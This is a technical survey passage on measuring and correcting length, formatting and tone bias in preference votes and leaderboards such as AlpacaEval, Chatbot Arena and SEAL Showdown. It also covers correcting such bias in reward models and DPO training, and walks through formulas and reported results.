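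Raters might also learn to recognise when they can't tell which answer is better. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so the skill could transfer to questions that nobody can check. A trainer could include pairs that raters have no way of judging and count a tie as the right response. If raters then declare a tie where they would otherwise have chosen by tone, those votes no longer reflect style bias, and the developer learns which questions to send to a specialist.

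Raters already differ widely in how often they declare ties. Ties made up 26% of the MultiPref votes that *ResponseRank* used, but only 4.9% of the votes that Lyu and colleagues collected. A high rate may reflect haste rather than good judgment, because calling a tie is the quickest way to finish. The developer would still need to mix in some questions with known answers, to find the raters who call a tie when a minute of arithmetic would have shown which answer was better.

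## Regression adjustment of win rates and leaderboard scores

Anyone can vote on a public leaderboard, so its operators can do little to train the raters and adjust the scores instead. They fit a regression that predicts each vote from the two models being compared and the measured style features of their answers, then rank the models by their coefficients. This method treats the whole coefficient on a style feature as bias, because the regression includes no data on which answers were correct.

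### Length-controlled AlpacaEval, term by term

AlpacaEval, the automatic benchmark that Dubois and colleagues corrected in 2024, has the tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 fixed instructions. An LLM judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. The designers at first did not correct for length because human raters had shown biases similar to the judge's. Once the benchmark became a leaderboard, it turned out that AI systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

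The correction predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

log-odds that the tested model wins = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term is the difference between a score for the tested model and a score for the baseline, as in the Bradley-Terry model. It is the same for every instruction.

The length term is a coefficient multiplied by tanh(length difference ÷ standard deviation of the length differences). Tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1, so the term is 0.76 times the coefficient when an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and 0.96 times the coefficient when it is two standard deviations longer. Each tested model has its own length coefficient.

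The instruction term accounts for tasks on which the baseline does unusually well or badly. Each instruction has a difficulty value, and each model has a coefficient for how much that difficulty affects it. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty values once, from all the models on the leaderboard, then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores.

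To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero, predict the result for every instruction, and average the predictions. This average is their estimate of the controlled direct effect described earlier.

Suppose a model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length coefficient is 1, the model term is −0.4 and the instruction term is 0. The regression predicts log-odds of 0.36, or a 59% chance of winning. Setting the length term to zero lowers the log-odds to −0.4 and the chance to 40%, so the correction ranks the model below the baseline even though the judge would usually pick its answer.

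The corrected figure keeps two properties of a win rate: a model compared with itself scores 50%, and if A scores 40% against B, B scores 60% against A. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lose these properties.

### How well it worked in 2024

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows win rates in percent for four of the six models.

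| Model | Win rate | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | Uncorrected | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | Corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Uncorrected | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Corrected | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | Uncorrected | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
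| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Uncorrected | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Corrected | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

Claude 2.1 prompted for detailed answers scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo prompted for concise ones before the correction, but more than 11 points lower after it. The correction also reduced the typical variation in a model's score between the three prompts from about 25% to 10%.

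Even after the correction, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 12 points higher with the detailed prompt than with the concise one. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a model prompted to be concise can leave out useful content along with the padding. Mixtral's corrected score stayed between 23.0% and 23.7% whichever prompt it received.

The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with the human rankings on *Chatbot Arena* from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This was the highest correlation of any benchmark Dubois and colleagues knew of at the time, although the improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

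Arena had not yet begun correcting for style, so these rankings included whatever bias its voters had. The most likely explanation is that the judge favoured length even more than the voters did, and the correction removed some of the excess. That brings the judge closer to the voters but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and accept that its voters may respond to surface features more than to facts.

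Models that wrote short answers gained the most from the adjustment. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The biggest losses were among open models trained on preference data, as one would expect if their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

Dubois and colleagues also tested the truncation trick described earlier, cutting short nearly all of GPT-4's answers and leaving only the best ones intact. Without their penalty on the length coefficient, the correction raised the doctored model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. With the penalty, it rose to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

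A simpler method, which averages the win rate separately over answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, did much worse, and the same trick gained 40.8 points. Another method, which divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference, resisted the trick best, with a gain of 3.6 points, but it agreed slightly less well with Arena's rankings and was more affected by changes in verbosity.

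### Models that always write long answers

A regression can estimate the result at equal length only if the data include pairs of answers close to equal in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If every answer from a model is longer than the baseline's, the corrected win rate is an extrapolation. The paper says this may have distorted some of its own results. It suggests prompting such models to write shorter or longer answers, although the prompt can also change the content.

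*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) adds a target length to 802 of the AlpacaEval prompts. The target for each prompt is the length of the shortest answer given by three strong models. The baseline answers all meet their targets. This tests how well a model writes to a given length, which may differ from how well it writes when no length is set.

The AlpacaEval correction also applies the same length coefficient to a model's answers on every instruction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that such an adjustment may not hold for new prompts, because the effect of length can vary between instructions. A judge may rightly want a long answer to a request for a travel plan and a short one to a yes-or-no question. An average coefficient would correct too little for one and too much for the other.

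Researchers still report length-adjusted scores. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) proposes a way to limit length during training and reports scores with and without a length term on Arena-Hard, another LLM-judged benchmark. On hard prompts, its method's score falls from 20.40 to 17.30 when the regression controls for length.

### Arena's style control

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied the same idea to human votes in 2024. They describe the method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post by the research group that then ran *Chatbot Arena*. Their regression adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

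log-odds that answer A wins = score of model A − score of model B + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)

The style features are the length of the answer in tokens and the number of headers, bold passages and lists. For each one, the style difference starts as

(amount in A − amount in B) ÷ (amount in A + amount in B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The researchers then normalise the results so that they can compare the coefficients. The regression estimates the style coefficients and the model scores together, and the leaderboard ranks models by their scores alone. The regression uses the same length coefficient for every model, unlike the AlpacaEval correction.

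When Arena's researchers fitted an extended version in 2025, the coefficient for length was 0.238. Suppose two models have equal scores and one of them writes an answer that is longer by one unit of the normalised feature. The log-odds that the longer answer wins are then 0.238, which gives

1 / (1 + e^−0.238) = 0.56

The longer answer wins about 56% of the time, the win rate expected from a 41-point lead on the leaderboard. The correction attributes all of this advantage to length and gives the two models equal scores.

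The 2024 coefficients depend on which features the regression includes.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS concludes that length is the dominant style factor and formatting is secondary. But the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the two features share much of their effect, and the regression divides it between them. A small coefficient for lists therefore doesn't show that voters ignore lists.

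Five models that tied for 6th place in the overall ranking before the correction ranked between 4th and 18th after it. The table includes four of them.

| Model | Uncorrected rank | Length only | Formatting only | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
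| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for formatting in the regression raises Claude 3 Opus much more than controlling for length does. The choice of features can therefore greatly affect an individual model's standing, even if length has the largest coefficient overall. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd place to a tie for 1st, while GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

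### Tone, emojis and Llama 4

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, both far smaller in magnitude than the 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero, at −0.004.

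The effect looks stronger in the uncorrected win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure also reflects any differences in length and in the quality of the models that wrote the answers. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for human preference and which gave long, emoji-filled answers, fell in the corrected ranking. Grok-3 also fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. The coefficient for emojis is so close to zero that they can explain little of Llama's fall. The length and cheerful tone of its answers are more likely causes.

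A style correction can lower such a model's score, but it can't show that the model differs from the public version. Arena addressed this separately. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), it said it was releasing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, would add the public version, and was changing its rules for model providers.

The tone categories also don't measure expressed confidence. The classifier's instructions describe a neutral answer as calm, factual and straightforward, but an answer can fit that description and still state something false with complete certainty. Because the correction has no term for this kind of confidence, it doesn't remove any votes such an answer gains by sounding certain.

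### Scale's leaderboard and the value of waiting

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard inside a chat application. Users talking to one model sometimes see a second model's answer beside the first and vote for the one they prefer. In the uncorrected votes, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. About 89% of the users had a college degree, so educated people can also prefer longer answers.

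The regression controls for length, Markdown, loading time and which model was already in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 8th, mainly because of the length of their answers. GPT-5 Chat rose from 2nd to 1st. Correcting for Markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th, because its answers often had no Markdown. With all the corrections together, it stayed 9th.

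People tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests that they associate a wait with careful thought, but acknowledges that factors missing from the regression could also explain the result. Reasoning at length before answering increases loading time, and the versions of Claude that do this did better than the standard versions on hard prompts. When Scale corrected for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 2nd to 7th. The correction may have removed some of the credit for better answers.

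The three leaderboards also measure length differently.

| Leaderboard | Who judges | How it measures a difference in length | Other style features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | An LLM | Standard deviations, levelling off for large differences | None |
| Arena (2024 version) | Visitors to the website | The difference divided by the sum | Headers, bold passages, lists |
| SEAL Showdown | Users of a chat application | Tokens | Markdown elements, loading time |

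On Scale's leaderboard, 20 extra tokens count the same whether the shorter answer has 20 tokens or 1,000. On Arena's proportional measure, before normalisation, they give a difference of 0.33 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Researchers can use the votes to test which measure better predicts people's choices.

### What Arena corrects in 2026

Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*, which explains that the Bradley-Terry model is easy to extend with extra features. Arena also publishes a style-controlled table for text. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti pointed out that this table lacked a model from the website's top ten, and a maintainer updated it in 2026.

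Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the leaderboard for models with web search went back to using the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default, without the style correction. Arena had noticed that style affected votes differently there and wanted to study the effect first. A coefficient estimated from ordinary chat might well have been wrong for answers full of search results.

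In May 2026, Arena added terms to its regressions for text, vision, search and documents to correct for two other biases. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and in these votes people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

The side of the screen is the ideal case for this kind of correction because it doesn't affect an answer's quality. If the operators assign sides at random, the whole coefficient is bias, and they can subtract it without an answer key. The advantage of a familiar company may not be all bias, since a model from that company might continue the conversation better.

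On July 30, 2026, Arena launched AutoEval, which uses a reward model trained on millions of human votes to score new models without waiting for people to vote on them, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). The reward model compares a new model's answers with answers from live conversations, and Arena combines the resulting votes with human votes on other models. Arena's *autoeval scores* says that it then follows "the exact same Arena ranking methodology". This implies that AutoEval scores for text include style control, but the page does not mention style control.

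Even if they do, the correction may be the wrong size. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model favoured long summaries more than the people it had learned from did. If Arena's reward model does the same, a length coefficient estimated mostly from human votes would remove too little. Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 between AutoEval and live scores for models released after the reward model's training data ended, so any such error can't be large for most models. That test measures agreement with voters, so it would not reveal a bias that the reward model and the voters share.

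### When length carries information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects judgments partly through the amount of information in an answer. If so, correcting for length can penalise models for giving more information. LMSYS similarly cautions that its own analysis is observational, and that length may be correlated with quality the regression doesn't measure. It gives the example of a step-by-step answer to a reasoning problem, which is longer and may also be better because of the steps.

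Including a score for each model in the regression avoids part of this problem. Suppose one model is more accurate than another by the same amount on every prompt, whether its answer is long or short. The regression attributes that advantage to the model, so the correction doesn't remove it. This holds even if the better model writes longer answers on average, as long as each model sometimes gives the longer answer.

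The protection fails when accuracy and length vary together from prompt to prompt. Suppose raters who notice many errors and have no length bias compare two models, C and D. In each pair, one model works through the problem in full and so writes the longer answer. C does this in 80% of pairs and D in the other 20%. In 40% of pairs only the longer answer is correct, and in the rest the two are equally correct. C is therefore correct more often than D, by 24 percentage points.

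If being correct adds 1.0 to the log-odds, the longer answer wins 59% of the time, whichever model wrote it. C therefore deservedly wins 56% of all votes. But the regression can explain every vote by length alone. It gives length a positive coefficient and both models the same score, so the corrected ranking shows a tie. Because the regression omits correctness, as described earlier, it attributes the advantage C gains from doing the work to a style bias that the raters don't have.

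To separate the effect of length from that of correctness, leaderboard operators would need to know which answers were correct, or to vary length without changing anything else. More votes or better measures of length would not help. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which could replace the observational coefficients with measured effects of presentation.

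### Checking the rankings against correct answers

On questions with an answer key, researchers can check whether a correction brings the ranking of models closer to their ranking by accuracy. Remeli and Hardt did this for LLM judges in *Correct Looks Better* (ICML 2026), using five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions. Five LLM judges compared pairs of answers without seeing the key. The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model and ranked between 10 and 27 models.

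The rankings closely matched those based on accuracy. On four of the five benchmarks, only 6 to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. Correcting for style and for the judges' preference for their own answers made little difference to the rankings, so style bias probably had not badly distorted them.

In 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the judges relied on superficial cues. Repetitive answers reduced the preference for a model from 81% to 29%. This effect disappeared when only one answer was correct.

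These uninformative pairs still helped to rank the models. Rankings based on them had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.68, compared with about 0.8 before. Since the two answers in each pair were equally correct, the information must have come from something other than correctness. Models that are right more often seem to write answers that look better, even when they are wrong or their rival is also right. Style can therefore be evidence of which model is more accurate, and correcting for it could remove that evidence along with the bias.

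Such evidence is reliable only until developers exploit it. Any developer can train a weak model to imitate the look of a strong one, as the developers of the open models on AlpacaEval may have done with length. A ranking that relied on appearance would then reward the imitation.

Remeli and Hardt limit their conclusion to questions with verifiable answers. Their closest test to a case where correctness is hidden from the judge used a weak judge on SimpleQA. When the judge marked each answer as correct or incorrect, the resulting ranking was 38.2% away from the true one. When it compared pairs of answers, the distance fell to 20%. A judge that often doesn't know the answer can still provide some information if it recognises enough errors for the effect to add up over many comparisons. The experiment can't show how human voters would do, or whether a correction helps when nobody recognises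 the errors.

### Measuring errors instead of style

In July 2026, Arena introduced a factuality ranking that provides a partial check on its own votes. It is based on a random sample of about 130,000 comparisons from Arena's text leaderboard and 40,000 from its search leaderboard. A language model lists the claims in each answer, leaving out opinions and anything else that can't be checked on the web. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a second, artificial vote on factual accuracy.

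Arena fits one set of scores to both human votes and factual votes, giving the factual votes a weight of 25%. On the factual vote, an answer that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. Refusing to answer therefore does not lose the factual vote, but it loses human votes. Arena estimates that 87% of the claims on its text leaderboard are true.

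Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that style control and factuality both address the worry that people will choose a false answer because of how it looks. Style control estimates how much presentation influenced the vote, while the factuality ranking, which is off by default, checks answers for errors. Arena now also argues that rewarding style isn't wrong in itself, because good formatting and prose help people.

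Arena describes the correlation between models' preference scores and their factual accuracy scores as weak and positive, a much weaker link than Remeli and Hardt found between judges' choices and accuracy. But the tasks are very different. A benchmark answer is mostly right or wrong, while an Arena voter may want a poem, a plan or a joke, and may reasonably prefer ten claims with one small error to a single true sentence.

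Arena could use these data to test style control on human votes directly, by calculating the scores with and without the style terms and seeing which set agrees better with the factual votes. The corrected scores should agree better if style control mainly removes bias that hides errors, but they may not if it mainly removes credit for useful detail. Arena's post doesn't report this comparison. Arena's search agents make mistakes, so a careful test would also have specialists check a sample of claims.

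The search agents can also check claims that voters can't. A visitor who asks whether two drugs interact may not know which answer is right, but a search agent may find the interaction in a public reference work. Correcting the votes for length and headings can't supply that fact. When the web has no answer, as may be the case for a question about legal strategy, Arena has only the votes, and its style correction still has to assume how much of the preference for a longer answer is bias.

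## Correcting length and formatting bias in reward models and preference training

A bias towards length puts some models in the wrong place on a leaderboard. When a reward model has this bias, language models trained with it learn to write longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that length accounted for much of the improvement from this training.

"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" trained small Llama models on three kinds of preferences: human votes on answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange (Stack), and dialogues in which a language model had been told to write one helpful and one unhelpful reply (RLCD). The researchers then compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length, in groups 20 tokens wide. Within these groups, only 2% of the rise in reward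 remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Training had lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few groups contained answers from both before and after training. When the researchers repeated the test with a stronger penalty on drifting from the starting model, the share rose to only 15%.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|

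An answer of the target length gets a reward of 1, and an answer half as long gets 0.5. The table compares this reward with ordinary training and with generating eight answers and keeping the longest, which needs no training. Win rates are against the model before training, as judged by simulated raters built on OpenAI's models.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
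| Tokens, ordinary reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Tokens, longest of eight | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Win rate, ordinary reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the reward models. A judge's preference for length can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest-of-eight answers were even longer but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model matters, because a model can't reach the target length by repeating itself without drifting far, so it learns to write more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Training for length can therefore add content that a judge rates highly,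 which makes it harder to tell how much of the gain is due to bias.

The original preferences favoured length only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would match 56% of the preferences in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The reward models had low confidence on most of the training pairs. Where their confidence was high, they usually scored the longer answer higher, including in most of the pairs they ranked wrongly.

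The researchers removed votes until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. This eliminated the correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack but left it at 0.62 on RLCD. Agreement with held-out WebGPT votes fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. Some loss was to be expected because those votes still favoured longer answers. On Stack, the model trained with the balanced data averaged 148 tokens per answer, compared with 257 for the ordinary model, and the simulated raters preferred its answers 57% of the time.

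### Charging for every token

The simplest correction subtracts something from the reward for each token. Singhal and colleagues used

corrected reward = reward + (1 − length ÷ N) × σ

where N is a length the answers should not exceed and σ is here the recent standard deviation of the rewards. If N is 200 and σ is 0.5, an answer of 100 tokens gains 0.25 and one of 300 tokens loses 0.25. The longer answer must then earn 0.5 more from the reward model to come out level.

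The length penalty assumes that every extra token earns the same undeserved reward, regardless of content. The size of the penalty is also a guess. On WebGPT and Stack, training with the penalty didn't raise the reward. On RLCD, it shortened the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the simulated raters preferred its answers to those from ordinary training only 44% of the time.

A fixed penalty per token can also reverse many of one reward model's choices while hardly affecting another's, because their scores have no common scale.

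### Splitting the reward in two

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, let the reward model learn the effect of length and then discard it. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. The researchers trained two sets of weights on the same list, one for a quality score and one for a length score. The two scores together have to explain the votes:

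voting loss = −log σ(quality + length score of the preferred answer − quality − length score of the other)

where σ is again the function that turns log-odds into a probability. A second part of the loss pushes the scores apart:

length loss = |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

This loss is lowest, at −1, when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score correlates perfectly with it. A further penalty keeps the two sets of weights at right angles. The language model is then trained using only the quality score.

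The method assumes that real quality is uncorrelated with length in the training data. If longer answers are better on average, the length score includes that difference in quality, and the developer loses it by discarding the score. The researchers acknowledge that some outside supervision is necessary, citing an earlier proof that hidden factors can't be separated without assumptions about the model and the data. Here the supervision is the token count, which measures length but not how much of its effect reflects real quality.

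They tested the method on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while agreement with held-out votes fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The ordinary reward model agreed with voters in 86.8% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer and 39.3% of those where they chose the shorter one. The quality score agreed with them in 82.4% and 45.4% of those pairs, respectively.

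These figures imply that the quality score was still higher for the longer answer in about 73% of test pairs, down from 78%, while voters chose the longer answer in only 66%. This is compatible with a correlation close to zero because the length loss compares answers to different prompts and handles preferred and rejected answers separately. It never directly restricts which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher.

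Language models trained on the quality score did better at the same average length, according to GPT-4 and eight college students. They also did better than models trained with a plain length penalty. The students' guidelines listed brevity among the criteria, but average length was the same, so brevity alone is unlikely to explain the preference.

A developer could also remove the effect of length from a finished reward model's scores as it computes them. The model represents each answer as a list of numbers and scores it with a weighted sum of those numbers. The developer would find the direction in which the list moves as answers get longer, then subtract each answer's movement in that direction before the sum. The result would depend on the examples used to find the direction. Ordinary long and short answers also differ in completeness, so using them would remove some credit for completeness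 too. Using answers edited only for style would reduce this problem, as long as the edits left the claims unchanged.

### A length term in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, because it treats the language model itself as one. An answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. Ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(u), where u is the preferred answer's reward minus the other answer's.

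Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO also exaggerates length. In a set of dialogues, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's project, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average, far outside the range in the data.

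Their correction, called R-DPO, adds one term:

loss = −log σ(u + α × (length of preferred answer − length of other))

With α = 0.01, the length term adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a preferred answer that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one. Because length already accounts for part of the vote, the language model learns less from it. At the start of training, when u is 0, such a vote has a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5, while a vote for an answer that is 50 tokens shorter has a weight of 0.62.

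Park and colleagues derive this term by adding a penalty of α per token to the training objective. One could equally assume that raters overvalue each token by α. Both interpretations give the same formula and trained model, so a developer can't tell from R-DPO whether it corrected a bias or imposed a preference for short answers.

The length term brought the average answer length close to that of the starting model. The answers' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose slightly for dialogue and fell slightly for summaries, but neither change was significant. Raising β also shortens answers, because it keeps the model closer to the starting model. At the same average length, the R-DPO models had win rates almost 20 percentage points higher in dialogue and almost 15 points higher in summaries than models shortened by raising β. At least in GPT-4's judgment, limiting length directly therefore worked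 better than limiting how far the model could change overall.

### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model without any new training or votes. They plot the rewards of many answers against their lengths, fit a smooth curve, and subtract it:

corrected difference = original difference − (curve at length of A − curve at length of B)

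Suppose a 1,500-character answer gets a reward of 2.5 and a 500-character answer gets 1.6. If the fitted curve of reward against length rises by 1.2 between those lengths, the correction turns the longer answer's 0.9 lead into a 0.3 lead for the shorter one. The fit gives more weight to answers of similar length, so the curve can flatten or bend, unlike a fixed penalty per token. Correcting 300,000 scores takes half a minute on one processor.

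Huang and colleagues state their assumption that the real difference in quality between outputs of any two lengths averages zero, so d is zero in the earlier notation. The JudgmentBench data would badly violate this assumption because the longer output was nearly always better. For such cases, they let the user subtract only a fraction of the curve, but the user has to choose the fraction.

They tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, in which each pair has a designated better answer. The correction raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average, compared with 2.18 for a simple length penalty, and lowered it by no more than about a point for any model. It also reduced the average size of the correlation with length from 0.29 to 0.02, whereas the penalty left it at 0.21 and made some models favour short answers.

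Since RewardBench has an answer key, the gain is evidence that these reward models had over-rewarded length on its questions. It doesn't establish that they over-reward length by the same amount elsewhere. The researchers also applied the correction to the number of headers, lists and bold passages, which raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

They then used the rewards to rank 184 language models. For one reward model, the correction raised the correlation between its rankings and Arena's from 0.88 to 0.97. The fixed length penalty had no effect on another reward model's rankings because its rewards are on a different scale.

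### When the right length depends on the prompt

All these methods use the same penalty, correlation or curve for every prompt. *One Bias After Another* objects to the AlpacaEval correction on the grounds that the effect of length can vary between instructions, and that objection also applies to these methods.

Fitting one curve of reward against length to answers from different prompts can also create a length bias where none existed. Training compares only answers to the same prompt, so adding 2 to every reward for one prompt changes nothing, and differences in reward between prompts mean very little. Suppose a reward model gives answers to yes-or-no questions an average of −1 and answers to coding questions an average of 1, and length doesn't affect its rewards within either group. If the yes-or-no answers average 100 characters and the coding answers 1,000, the fitted curve rises by 2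 points over 900 characters. If the curve is roughly straight, the correction would lower a coding answer's reward by about 0.22 points relative to an equally good answer that is 100 characters shorter.

One remedy is to generate several answers to each prompt and compare each answer's length and reward with the averages for that prompt. Singhal and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the correlation between length and reward within prompts. Huang and colleagues could have fitted the curve in the same way, because their training experiment had five answers to each prompt.

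A developer could go further and fit a separate curve for each type of question. This would show more accurately how much the reward model's score rises with length in travel plans, for example, but not how much it should rise. If longer travel plans are better, subtracting the curve for travel plans removes the higher scores that the longer ones deserve.

If a user asks for a particular length, such as 50 words, a script can check whether the answer complies, and no rater has to decide how much detail is appropriate. But this check doesn't help to judge the content, and most prompts don't specify a length.

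### One bias parameter per rater

Developers have to choose the strength of the correction in R-DPO. BA-DPO estimates it from the votes, and works with any style feature that can be measured, including formatting. Ferrara and colleagues define its loss as

loss = −log σ(u + rater's bias × style difference)

The style difference is 1 if only the preferred answer has the feature, −1 if only the other does, and 0 if both or neither do. Training adjusts the language model and the biases together, then discards the biases.

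If a rater's bias toward long answers is 0.8, a vote for the longer answer has a weight of 0.31 at the start of training and a vote for the shorter one has a weight of 0.69, so the model learns more from this rater's votes for short answers. Votes between answers of similar length keep the ordinary weight of 0.5.

The researchers tried three ways of representing the biases: a pooled bias shared by all raters, a shared average plus a deviation for each rater, and a separate bias for each rater with no shared average. The third worked poorly. On real votes from 227 people, it removed only 17% of the lengthening that DPO caused, and almost as much (16%) when the raters' identities were shuffled. Each separate bias changes only when its own rater's votes come up, so the average bias rises too slowly to stop the language model from learning the preference first.

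The pooled version corrected the language model about as well as the version with deviations, which fits the earlier point that training passes on only the average bias. Ferrara and colleagues suggest, however, that the deviations could flag biased raters while votes are still coming in. A developer could then give those raters more training, although the estimates only show who leans further than the others.

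### The starting model's rate or a chosen one

The identification theorem discussed earlier implies that the votes can't determine how much of the shared preference belongs in the bias and how much in the language model. In BA-DPO, the split depends on the training settings. The bias starts at zero and has a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.0000005 for the small language model. The bias therefore learns most of the shared preference before the language model can, so the model still shows the feature at close to its original rate.

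This depends on how fast the language model learns relative to the bias estimate. When the researchers made the language model learn four times as fast in one test, the correction removed 72% of one planted bias instead of 93%, and 55% of another instead of 84%. The estimated bias was almost the same, but the language model had already learned part of the preference by the time the bias was estimated.

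The alternative is to set a target rate. The required shift in reward is

shift = β × (log-odds of the target rate − log-odds of the current rate)

Ferrara and colleagues tried this on a DPO model that signed its answers with a woman's name 96% of the time and a name associated with Black people 99% of the time. They had it write signed answers, swapped the first names to make pairs, and trained it on these pairs with a fixed bias term and no votes. The calculated shift lowered the rates to only 74% and 75%, because training ended too soon. With a larger shift to compensate, they reached 50% and 47%. Developers can therefore get close to a rate they choose.

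### Planted biases

The names came from a dataset that Ferrara and colleagues built to test the method. They took 7,177 pairs of answers from a public collection and signed most of them with first names that signal gender and race. Sixty simulated raters then voted according to the rater model, with biases the researchers had chosen, averaging about 1 in log-odds for each attribute. The starting model used each group of names equally often.

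| Small model | Probability of a woman's name | Probability of a name associated with Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50% | 52% |
| DPO | 96% | 99% |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 55% | 61% |

Across two models and both versions, BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of the shift DPO had caused. A third model gave similar results. The estimated biases of individual raters correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race.

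Racial bias was harder for the small model because one group of raters had the opposite bias, so the votes partly cancelled. The average bias was 1.13, but the pooled votes showed a bias of only 0.70 when two copies of an answer differed only in the racial association of the name. The shared parameter converged to slightly less than 0.70, and the language model learned some of the remaining bias.

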